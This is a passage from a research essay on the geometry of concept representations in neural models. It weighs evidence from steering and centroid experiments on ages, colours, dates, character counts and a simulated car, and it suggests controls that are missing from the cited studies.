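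The evidence for ages comes mainly from steering. One of the paths Wurgaft and colleagues show runs from age 36 to 91 in 50 points, so each step is a little over a year. The output moves through the ages in order, but nearly every age along the path has its own centroid on the spline, and the experiment doesn't examine what lies between two whole ages.

Bhalla and colleagues steered between centroids for temperatures and for colours written as hex codes. The model's temperature descriptions and colour names changed smoothly and predictably. These outputs can express intermediate values better than day names can. The next step would be to compare the interpolated points with activations for real inputs at the same temperature or hue.

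*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that comparison because it uses real inputs all the way round the colour wheel. It took 100 evenly spaced hues and computed a centroid for each in models that process both images and text. The centroids formed a continuous loop, with the hues that people call "green" bunched together. The paper's explanation is that the model's vocabulary distorts the colour wheel. But the HSV wheel it used isn't evenly spaced to the human eye either, and a wide range of its hues looks green. A control would repeat the test with hues at equal perceptual distances.

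An image generator's output can show the intermediate value directly. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) steered between colours and produced a series of images that went from red to magenta through intermediate hues. Other series went from blue to grey and from white through red to black. These are selected examples, so they show that intermediate colours are possible but don't measure how reliably a given coordinate produces the right one.

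Dates have real examples along almost the whole curve. Using half of Modell's songs, films and books for the fit gives about 210 works for each year in it. But a model that distinguished only decades could still produce a curve in the right order, so the test must check the order of years within a decade. Barenholtz's results for historical figures suggest that a model could fail this test, since every representation he tested ordered people poorly within a century.

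*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* found that a circle best fits dates within a year. Its method could be extended to test whether 30 April lies between the centres of April and May or with the rest of April. The existing cluster shape puts all labels equally far apart, so it can't represent twelve clusters arranged in a circle. A researcher could add that shape, giving every date in a month the same position, and compare it with the smooth circle.

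The number of characters in a line is another concept with closely spaced values. The centroids that Gurnee and colleagues computed for all 150 counts follow a continuous curve, but a centroid can fall between two clusters of activations here too. Their classifier's typical error of 5 characters doesn't rule out such clusters. If activations sat at just ten points along the curve, 15 characters apart, estimating the count from the nearest point would give a typical error of about 4 characters. Plotting individual activations along the curve would show whether they cluster.

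The clearest positive case so far comes from a small video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on a simulated car in a valley. The car's position is continuous, so the training frames include positions all along the track. They fitted a smooth curve to the mean activations of 100 narrow ranges of position, then steered from a position near the bottom of the valley to one near the goal at the top, both along the curve and along a straight line. Steering along the curve generated frames of the car moving smoothly up the hill, whereas along the straight line the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination.

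They also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along this curve and distances along a curve of the model's output probabilities. They calculated those probabilities from each activation's distance to points on the fitted curve, so part of the agreement comes from the calculation itself, and the correlation is weaker evidence than the frames.
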